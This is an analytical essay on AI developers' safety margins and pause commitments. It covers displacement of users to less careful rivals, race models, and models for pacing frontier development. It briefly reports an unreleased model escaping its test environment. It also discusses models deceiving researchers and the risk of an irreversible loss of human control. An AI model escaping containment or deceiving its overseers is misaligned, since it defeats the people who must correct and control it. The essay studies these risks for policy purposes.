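Anthropic made the best-known argument from displacement in February 2026, when the third version of its safety policy dropped its 2023 promise to pause if protections were late. It argued that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

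Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It was unsure from its tests whether models had passed its thresholds, so it had only a weak public case that other companies should act too. Governments had moved slowly. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the protections at the higher levels, such as security that could stop the most capable state attackers.

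The old commitment was also looser than many people thought. In an assessment that GovAI published but that gives their own views, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so could have forced a pause.

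Three commitments that depend on competitors replaced the general one. The first two concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has the lead |
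| All competitors with such models can show strong protections | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These leave a large gap, because neither of the first two rows applies if competitors are close behind and even one has weak protections. This is the situation Anthropic fears, and probably the most likely one. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which is a statement of intent. The company also has a firmer internal check. If it proceeds partly because its model adds little to the risk that others already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

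OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it.

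OpenAI's conditions are sensible for a single adjustment, but they do little to prevent a series of them. If ten adjustments across the industry each raise the total risk by 5 percent, an increase that nobody might call meaningful, together they raise it by 63 percent. The clause may change, since OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

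### Replies to the argument

One objection is that any developer can use this argument, because nearly every developer can point to someone it considers less careful. Suppose two developers each cause 10 harms per million uses without a margin and 4 with one, and each believes the other causes 50. Each will abandon its margin if it expects to lose more than 13 percent of its use to the other. But both actually cause 10, so both margins would have helped however many users left. Both developers stay at 10 instead of falling to 4, and both believe they acted responsibly. A developer that wants to rely on displacement should therefore take its rivals' figures from outside tests, not from its own opinion of them.

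The argument also assumes that rivals wouldn't follow a cautious example. Even a small chance that they would can change the answer. Suppose a developer and its rival each handle a million uses. The developer's margin cuts its harms from 10 to 4 but sends 20 percent of its use to the rival, which causes 50 per million:

| Outcome | Total harms |
|---|---|
| No margin | 60 |
| Margin, and the rival changes nothing | 63.2 |
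| Margin, and the rival copies it and falls to 20 per million | 27.2 |

The margin makes matters slightly worse if the rival does nothing. But if the rival copies it, the rival's existing users become safer too. The margin is worth adopting if the chance that the rival copies it is more than about 9 percent.

Companies have copied safety policies before. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first, and that some companies later built similar classifiers against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such frameworks, which also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is good evidence that developers copy documents and moderately expensive safeguards, but weaker evidence that they would copy a pause, which costs far more.

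OpenAI has refuted the strong claim that competition makes a unilateral pause impossible. In February, an Anthropic executive had said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development without help from regulators, Semafor reported. Six months later, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports. OpenAI later said that the decision had set it back competitively. Altman told staff that he hoped rivals would follow, according to *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (Free Press Journal, 2026), and in November Anthropic announced its own six-week delay. Anthropic may not have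 been following OpenAI, however, and OpenAI acted only after something had gone wrong.

Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's change but then warmed to it. They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They value the new public risk reports and safety goals, although Anthropic largely evaluates its own work. It is hard to rebut their argument that, if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also have made more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

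Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause to develop a protection that may be impossible to build. It gives little reason to reject ordinary margins. Anthropic says it put its ASL-3 protections in place alone and at "reasonable costs". A developer that wants to skip two weeks of testing or loosen a filter can't rely on the argument against a pause that might last years. It has to show that its particular margin would drive away enough use to fail the break-even test.

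### What happened when Fable 5 went offline

The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the nearest thing to an experiment on displacement. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred Anthropic, with immediate effect, from giving foreign nationals inside or outside the country access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to the company statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026).

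The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter arguing that the order would slow the people who repair software before attackers can exploit it. Stokel-Walker adds that companies, especially outside the United States, might turn to weaker tools, Chinese systems or workarounds that are harder to monitor. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, argued that leaving allies' infrastructure less protected would hurt American security too.

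The best public data on where users went come from OpenRouter, a platform that lets software developers switch easily between many companies' models. An unsigned study, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), gives weekly shares of its traffic:

| Supplier | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
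| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The study concludes that Z.ai, a Chinese company, took most of the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic's share of traffic fell 3.1 percentage points, or 15 percent, from its peak, but that peak included traffic from the excitement over the Fable 5 launch. Compared with the week before the launch, its share fell only 1.5 points, or 8 percent. Because the whole platform was growing, Anthropic's traffic was more than a fifth higher at the end of June than at the start.

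Google lost 3.2 points over the same month and DeepSeek lost 6.8, although neither had a model taken away. A better explanation for much of the movement is that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, at a tenth of Fable 5's price and with weights that anyone could download. The study's figures for Z.ai should also be read with caution, because it reports a share of zero in early June while its own daily data show an older GLM model with nearly 2 percent of the traffic.

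If we treat 15 percent as an upper estimate of displacement, it is far below a margin's 55 percent limit against a slightly more careless rival, but just above the 13 percent limit against a very careless one. The lower estimate of 8 percent is below both limits. Both estimates probably overstate displacement among ordinary business customers, who can't change suppliers as easily as OpenRouter's users can.

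Data on business spending show no lasting loss for Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which draws on payments by American companies, found that 43.5 percent of businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), which uses card payments, found that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI that month. Some customers may have moved to OpenAI for a few weeks and come back, but OpenAI also has extensive safeguards, so such a move does much less harm than a move to an unprotected model.

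The shutdown is still weak evidence of how much activity would move because of a developer's own safety margin. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies depended on it, and most could fall back on Opus 4.8. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so few users could switch to a close American substitute. A longer restriction on a well-established model could move far more use to other developers. The data also count only tokens and payments, so they can't show whether attackers moved.

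### Why companies choose Chinese models

American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models like GLM-5.2 seems at first to be stronger evidence of displacement. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting them, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the reasons they gave were that the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

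None of those reasons is a complaint about excessive caution. The shift also began before the Fable 5 order. The four most popular models on OpenRouter were already Chinese in the week the government issued it, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). In early 2025, Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of DeepSeek R1's release, according to RAND figures cited in *Quantitative Analysis*. A good, cheap new model can evidently move a tenth of the market without any change in safety margins.

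Safety measures could still matter indirectly if they raise prices. Gordon reports that a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20 percent more computing. If Anthropic had a similar overhead and passed all of it on to customers, removing it would lower Fable 5's price to about $42, still about 12 times DeepSeek's. Price per token exaggerates the difference, because some cheap models use more tokens for the same task. Even allowing for that, safety measures would explain only a small part of the gap.

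Customisation is a harder case. A company that downloads a model can retrain it for its own purposes, and it can also remove the safeguards. A developer that keeps its weights private for safety reasons therefore loses some customers who want to customise the model. Surveys that ask customers for their reasons will miss the effect of this precaution, because those customers may never mention safety.

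A developer can measure much of this displacement with an experiment. It could apply a stricter filter to 100,000 randomly chosen accounts, keep the current filter for another 100,000, and compare how many users leave within three months. If 4 percent leave the first group and 3 percent leave the second, the stricter filter has driven away about 1 percent of users. With groups this large, that difference is very unlikely to be chance. The developer can then ask a sample of those who left which model they use now. The experiment won't measure where attackers go, or whether a loss of reputation drives away more people later. But it would give the developer an estimate for ordinary users before it chooses a filter for everyone.

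### Lessons from carbon leakage

Governments that tax carbon face a similar problem, because factories may move to countries that don't. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home, so at 100 percent the tax does not reduce total emissions.

The same measure works for AI. Suppose the margin in the opening example moves 10 percent of use to a rival. The developer's harms fall from 10 to 3.6, a drop of 6.4. If the rival causes 15 harms per million uses, its total rises by 1.5, so the leakage is 23 percent. If the rival causes 50 per million, the leakage is 78 percent.

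Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 studies of carbon leakage in 2014. Most simulated a policy in advance, and they predicted leakage of 5 to 25 percent, with an average of 14. Researchers who looked for leakage after a policy took effect have often found less. In 2019 Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan examined trade in European manufactured goods and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage. But Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found in 2015 that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8 percent more carbon in goods from countries without them.

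Leakage is therefore real but usually far too small to cancel out a policy's effect. An industry that warns of leakage can often win free permits, so it has a reason to exaggerate. AI developers have a similar reason to exaggerate when they warn that strict rules will drive users to careless rivals.

Europe's carbon price was low for years, and industries exposed to foreign competition received many permits free, so the small effect is weak evidence of what a much stricter policy would do. AI activity could also move faster than steel production, because a software company can sometimes switch models in an afternoon, while moving a steelworks takes years. But a user who leaves the best AI model usually has to accept a worse one, while steel is much the same wherever it is made.

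Carbon policy also suggests a remedy. Some governments charge importers for the carbon in their goods, which removes much of the advantage of producing elsewhere. In the studies that Branger and Quirion reviewed, such charges cut average leakage from 14 to 6 percent. The equivalent for AI would be to apply the same safety rules to every model sold in a market, wherever its developer is based. These rules would be harder to enforce for models that people can download and run themselves.

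### What race models add

Displacement is most extreme when developers race towards a technology that only one of them will control. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus s wins. The winner's technology then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

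A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Suppose two teams know that one is ahead in ability by an amount Δ. The team behind will keep cutting safety until winning is worth no more to it than letting the leader win:

safety of the team behind = (1 − e) × safety of the leader

The leader can afford to be safer by Δ and still win. Solving the two conditions gives

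safety of the leader = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

If the gap is 0.3 and each team regards the other's victory as worthless, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If each thinks the other's victory is half as good as its own, the chance falls to 40 percent. If each thinks it is at least 70 percent as good, the chance falls to zero.

This result bears on the argument for dropping a pause commitment. A developer that believes a rival's success would be terrible has a high e, and in this model that belief makes the race more dangerous. The belief may be true, but if developers exaggerate one another's carelessness, they cause much of the danger they are worried about.

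More competitors also make the race more dangerous, since the leader is usually less far ahead. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is complete, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowing more about abilities can also raise the risk. If two teams know nothing about either side's ability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent instead of 67. Publishing measures of progress may therefore intensify a race, unless the developers also use them to agree on limits.

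The model has one race and one winner, whereas actual AI developers sell rival products side by side, and a cautious one can keep most of its customers. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down, which isn't true of a classifier that a separate team builds in advance. It does show why a clear leader may be able to take a precaution that would be very hard for one of five evenly matched developers, though its percentages aren't forecasts.

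Jay Pil Choi, Doh-Shin Jeon and Domenico Menicucci found in a 2026 model that competition can cause both premature and delayed release. A developer might rush to reach customers first. One possible reason to wait too long is to learn from the problems a rival runs into by releasing first. A regulator that assumes every developer is rushing and imposes the same delay on all of them could therefore further delay releases that are already too late.

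Shared rules can directly reduce how much activity moves to less careful developers. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each agreed threshold before going further, but it did not specify the first threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Free Press Journal reports that antitrust law may also hinder an agreement among competitors to slow down.

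When a group of developers follows the same rule, use counts as displaced only if it leaves the whole group. Suppose a strict filter would drive away 20 percent of one developer's users, and three quarters of those would switch to another company that follows the rule. Only 5 percent of the developer's users would then move to a less careful supplier. If one developer adopts a margin alone and it fails the break-even test against a very careless rival, the same margin would pass easily if the whole group adopted it.

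## Spending a lead over rivals on safety work

A developer ahead of its rivals can slow down for a while and still be first. In the race model, this let the leader choose more safety than the team behind. A developer's lead is the number of months it is ahead of its closest rival, and it can spend those months on caution.

A lead over rivals improves safety only if the developer uses the time for safety work. A laboratory that simply stops for a year resumes with the same methods and dangers, and its rivals are closer. If its researchers spend that year learning to detect when a model is deceiving them, every later model is safer. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to hold back AI development from progress in making AI safe. A lead makes it easier to hold back, but the developer still has to work out how to make AI safer.

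In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He says models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks today's models are far better subjects, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

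### How long the lead is

Estimates of the American lead over China range from almost nothing to several months. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, puts it at seven months. The nonprofit AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, estimates four to eight. But State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the view that the gap in model performance has effectively closed.

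The estimates differ partly because a lead can consist of better models, better research or more computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has nine times as much computing power for AI.

A month's pause may use up less than a month of lead. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. On those figures, each month of a complete halt would use up between a third and two thirds of a month of lead.

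These are leads of one country over another. A single company may have a much shorter lead over its nearest domestic competitor, so it can't use the national lead for safety work unless the other companies in its country slow down too.

### Proposals for pacing development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week later, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways to do it. Its staff have since estimated how much delay some newer proposals would cause, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

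| Proposal | Limit | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | All computing power serves customers for a time | No training of stronger models |
| AI Futures Project | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Only 5% left for making models stronger |
| AI Futures Project | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Slows progress most when it is fastest |
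| AI Futures Project | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Total risk falls from 75% to about 40%, in its example |
| Larsen and Dean | At most 15% of computing power for making models stronger, from January 2027 | About a year's delay |
| Amodei's proposed law | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve its successors | About two months' delay to fully automated AI research |
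| Anthropic's trial | The same wait, but for 14 days | About two weeks' delay |
| Anthropic's training delay | Six weeks before training its next model | Two or three days' delay to dangerous abilities |

(Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI.)

Lifland estimates that the six-week pause in the last row delays dangerous abilities by only a few days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is paused. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay, but the true figure would have to be about fifteen times his estimate to reach six weeks.

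In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability, so waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their safety research because regulators can't easily distinguish it from work that makes models stronger. A company that used the resources it had set aside for safety to improve its models would then have to share the results with its competitors.

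In August the group considered a limit on monthly risk the best option if assessors could apply it well, but by November it preferred limits on computing power. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the group's blog, argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so a company could carry on as before with an assessor's approval. A limit on computing power is easier to check, but it guarantees nothing about risk.

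### How Gan's model works

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay. Its model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone the AI Futures Project calls Automated Coder. It ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months.

In the model, a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the laboratory uses 50 percent of it to make its AI models stronger, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent to do safety research.

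The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the rate at which it strikes per month, if it hasn't happened already. Running the current model creates some of this hazard, which builds up with time. Advancing to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody knows yet, creates the rest, and that part builds up with every gain in ability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

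hazard = (hazard of running the model + hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard at a given ability and speed. With the usual 5 percent of computing power devoted to safety research, each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so a twentyfold increase, from 5 percent to all of it, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

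If H is the hazard summed over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a chance of about 11 percent.

Slowing down can increase the danger, because a slower laboratory runs each model for longer and still has to take every step. In Gan's scenario, limits close to the AI Futures Project's minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

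The regulator promises to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of ability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This 12-month limit represents the lead, since a rival could overtake a laboratory that fell further behind its original schedule.

### Whether both promises are possible

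The final model is the most dangerous. Without any safety knowledge, running it would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, which corresponds to an average wait of 11 days before catastrophe. The laboratory has to bring that below the ceiling in the time available:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary cut in hazard | 2.82 / 0.0492 | About 57-fold |
| Number of halvings | ln 57 / ln 2 | About 5.8 |
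| Fastest possible halving | All computing power on safety research | 2.9 months |
| Minimum time for safety work | 5.8 halvings, before rounding | 17.2 months |
| Time available | 18 months at full speed + 12 months of lead | 30 months |

The laboratory can keep both promises if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, because the work would then take 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research is only half as productive, the work takes more than 34 months and no plan can keep both. Productivity must be at least 57 percent (17.2 / 30) of what Gan assumes for the promises to be compatible.

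This is a minimum because it leaves no computing power for building the stronger models, so Gan also looks for a plan that would work in practice.

### Learning first, then resuming

In Gan's plan, the laboratory uses its whole lead at the start. For 12 months, it puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't improve its models. It then follows its original development path exactly a year late.

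The plan works because computing power quadruples during the year of waiting. Making models stronger at the original pace then takes 12.5 percent of the laboratory's computing power instead of 50 percent, so the laboratory can put the other 87.5 percent into safety research for the remaining 18 months. Under this plan, the laboratory keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. That threshold is only about a fifth higher than the lowest one possible under any plan.

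Customers get nothing for 30 months, so Gan also calculates a cheaper version:

| Plan | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 8% at the lowest workable productivity, 2% at the assumed one | All | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide it between safety and customers | 8% at the assumed productivity | About half | 4.1% |

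The five-year losses look small because most of the value comes late, when models are better and computing power is far more plentiful. But a company with no customers for 30 months would struggle to pay for that growth, which Gan assumes will continue whatever the company does. The cheaper plan is more realistic, although it still closes the service for 7.5 months.

The low risks come from the safety work much more than from the ceiling. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed.

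All these figures follow from judgments rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of lead from the AI Futures Project, which had offered its risk figures "for the sake of example". Gan then worked out the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that careful regulation would cut the risk to 40 percent. The model can't show that a pause would work, because Gan built it on the assumption that one would. It can be used to work out what else someone who accepts those guesses should believe.

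Many people estimate a much lower risk. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk doesn't change whether the two promises are compatible, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion, but it means the same pause prevents much less harm.

The productivity of safety research matters most, and developers could learn more about it. A developer could keep one model unchanged, plant hidden faults in copies of it, and measure how many its researchers find at the start and end of six months' work. Repeating the test on a stronger model would show how much of that progress carries over. The results wouldn't give the chance of catastrophe, but they would be a better basis than a guess for deciding whether an extra six months is worth having.

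### Counting the lives lost through delay

Gan counts the services that customers lose but not the people who die while they wait. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) focuses on those deaths. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could cure ageing and most diseases, people who die shortly before it arrives lose a great deal. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

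Suppose someone has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Developing it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. Bostrom's simplest model has the same limit, but he doesn't claim that such a risk is acceptable. The calculation compares developing superintelligence with never having it, while a developer considering a pause is choosing between having it now and having it later.

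In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds that it is often best to reach high ability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He considers only people alive today. In the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he left out a planned analysis of how to minimise existential risk.

A simple calculation combines his concern with Gan's. Suppose that 0.75 percent of people die each year, that safe superintelligence would have saved them, and that the pause itself is safe. Another year of pausing is then worthwhile while it lowers H, the total hazard, by more than 0.0075. The best length depends on the initial danger and the speed of safety research:

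| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | Research halves the hazard every 8 months | Every 4 years | Research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 years | 20 years | No pause |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 5 years | No pause |
| 1% | 4 months | No pause | No pause |

The 8-month column is close to Gan's assumption for the usual share of computing power. In the rows where the danger is high, slow research lengthens the best pause because the work takes longer and is still worth doing, but where the danger is low, it leaves too little benefit to justify any pause.

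People who are old or ill would prefer a shorter wait. Someone with a 5 percent chance of dying each year would choose about nine months where the average person would choose 2.6 years. This is why Bostrom's timelines shorten when he gives extra weight to the worst off. Counting future generations favors a longer wait, because a catastrophe would prevent their lives while a pause would only postpone them.

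Only the four-month pause in the table fits within a one-year lead. A country that wanted a longer pause would have to use up its lead and then resume development, or persuade its rivals to slow down too. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small will take many years, so they want American companies to pause as soon as possible while the government seeks an agreement with China. In July their group proposed an international plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

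The calculation also assumes that a pause ends on schedule. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, warns that a pause would frighten off investors and be very hard to reverse. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk that a halt would last extremely long, since people are unlikely to forget a technology this valuable. A pause seems less likely to overrun if companies keep serving customers, since they would still have revenue and a reason to resume.

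### If safety research needs stronger models

Bostrom would pause late, while Gan's plan pauses at the start. Their disagreement depends partly on whether today's research will still help with tomorrow's models. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves computing power from making models stronger to safety research:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
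|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, where both research improves a lot and early knowledge loses much of its value. Even there, starting at once is only about three percentage points worse than waiting.

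Starting too late is worse. Three quarters of the hazard at full speed falls in the last three months, but by then there is little time left for new knowledge to help and the current model is itself dangerous. Gan gives the value of an extra month as

value = knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

Pausing at the start lowers the total hazard by about 0.117 (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). By month 16 of 18, a further pause makes a catastrophe more likely. A developer unsure when to pause should therefore lean towards pausing early in the 18 months.

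Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a reason not to apply the advice to pause early to much weaker models. Even under Gan's mildest assumption, research on the first model can halve the hazard of later ones several times. If that research taught developers almost nothing about later models, an early pause would waste the lead.

### If rivals catch up

Gan assumes that the rival will catch up at a fixed time, but a real rival can speed up, steal a model or slow down too. Parrack argues that the United States could recover from a pause because it has more computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. A laboratory that had used up a six-month lead could then rebuild it in about seven months. But it would spend those months racing, possibly just when its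 models were becoming most dangerous.

The advantage in computing power could also shrink. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that looser American export rules could bring China's domestic supply forward by two to three years in 2026 alone. A regulator that plans to use a lead for safety work should check such figures regularly, because a one-year lead may shrink to eight months between August and December.

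Theft is the more immediate problem. If a rival can copy the best American model overnight, the lead is already worth very little, so a pause gives up less than it seems to. Parrack and the AI Futures Project think a slowdown could even protect the lead by giving companies time to improve their security. That is a good reason to put security work first in any pause.

Parrack adds that a slower pace may barely delay progress overall, since accidents and forced pauses have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. This argument is plausible for a small slowdown, but it can't justify a year's halt.

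### If the pause comes too early

A country that uses up its lead on safety work in 2027 won't have it in 2029. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits should begin at around the Automated Coder milestone, and its members' median forecasts for reaching that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting now would clearly help, while others expect little or no benefit.

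Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume in a worse position. Computing power that accumulates during a halt could also allow a sudden burst of progress afterwards. Gan finds that such a burst can lower the risk because the laboratory spends less time at each dangerous level, but this result depends on the assumption that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous.

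Waiting for a clear sign of danger is also risky. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected. The government may change its mind, or AI may reach the next milestone before the government agrees that the last one was reached.

Gan finds that, for a pause followed by a return to the original path, the best choice is to spend the whole lead or none of it. But the regulator in Gan's analysis already knows how dangerous each future AI model will be without protection. A real developer will discover some dangers late and need time to deal with them, so it might want to spend part of its lead early and keep the rest.

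A leading developer can start much of the safety work without giving up any of its lead. In Gan's model, taking computing power from customers for safety research leaves the development dates unchanged. The AI Futures Project recommends trials that reserve 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety research, and a developer could begin one now. If it took that computing power from customers, they would get slower service or higher prices, but the developer would still have its months of lead for problems that nobody has found yet.

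## Checking whether a margin is too thick or too thin

A developer sets its margins before it knows how the tests will go or how the model and its users will behave. As evidence comes in, the developer has to decide whether to keep, widen or trim each margin. Spare time is the easiest margin to check, because the developer can compare its progress with the schedule every day.

### Tracking a buffer as work uses it up

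Planners who use the critical chain method keep a project's spare time in one shared buffer and watch how fast it disappears. TOCICO, a body that certifies practitioners of the method, defines the burn rate as

burn rate = share of the buffer used / share of the work done

A rate of 1 or less is good. In TOCICO's example, a project has six weeks of work and a three-week buffer, and one task gets stuck after two weeks. A week later, a third of the work is done and a third of the buffer is gone, so the rate is 1. If the task is still stuck a week after that, the rate is 2 and the project is in trouble.

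Managers decide in advance what they will do at each level. Under the *Senior Managers' and Project Managers' Guide to Critical Chain* (2024), from Britain's Association for Project Management, they do nothing while a project is green, prepare a recovery when it turns yellow and act at once when it turns red. The colours depend on both percentages. The Advanced Projects Institute (2000) uses only the buffer. Managers take no action in the first third, make a plan in the middle third and act in the last. It also recommends checking at least once in every third of the buffer, and acting if four readings in a row move the same way.

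The table uses the five evaluations from the scheduling example, with 30 days of work and a buffer of about 15 days. The last column assumes that overruns are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Day | Work done | Buffer used | Burn rate | Chance of finishing on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 7% | 0.2 | 99% |
| 18 | 40% | 40% | 1.0 | 94% |
| 24 | 47% | 67% | 1.4 | 83% |
| 36 | 80% | 80% | 1.0 | 82% |

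The burn rate looks healthier on day 36 than on day 24, but the chance of finishing on time is no better. With a fifth of the work left, the remaining uncertainty is almost half of what it was at the start, because it shrinks with the square root of the work left. A manager should therefore want a burn rate well below 1 near the end.

The developer should estimate the share of work done by asking the testers how many more days they need, because APM warns that the last tenth of a task can take as long as everything before it. When the chart turns red, the developer should raise a usage cap, add testers or move the launch, and not let the testers catch up by searching less.

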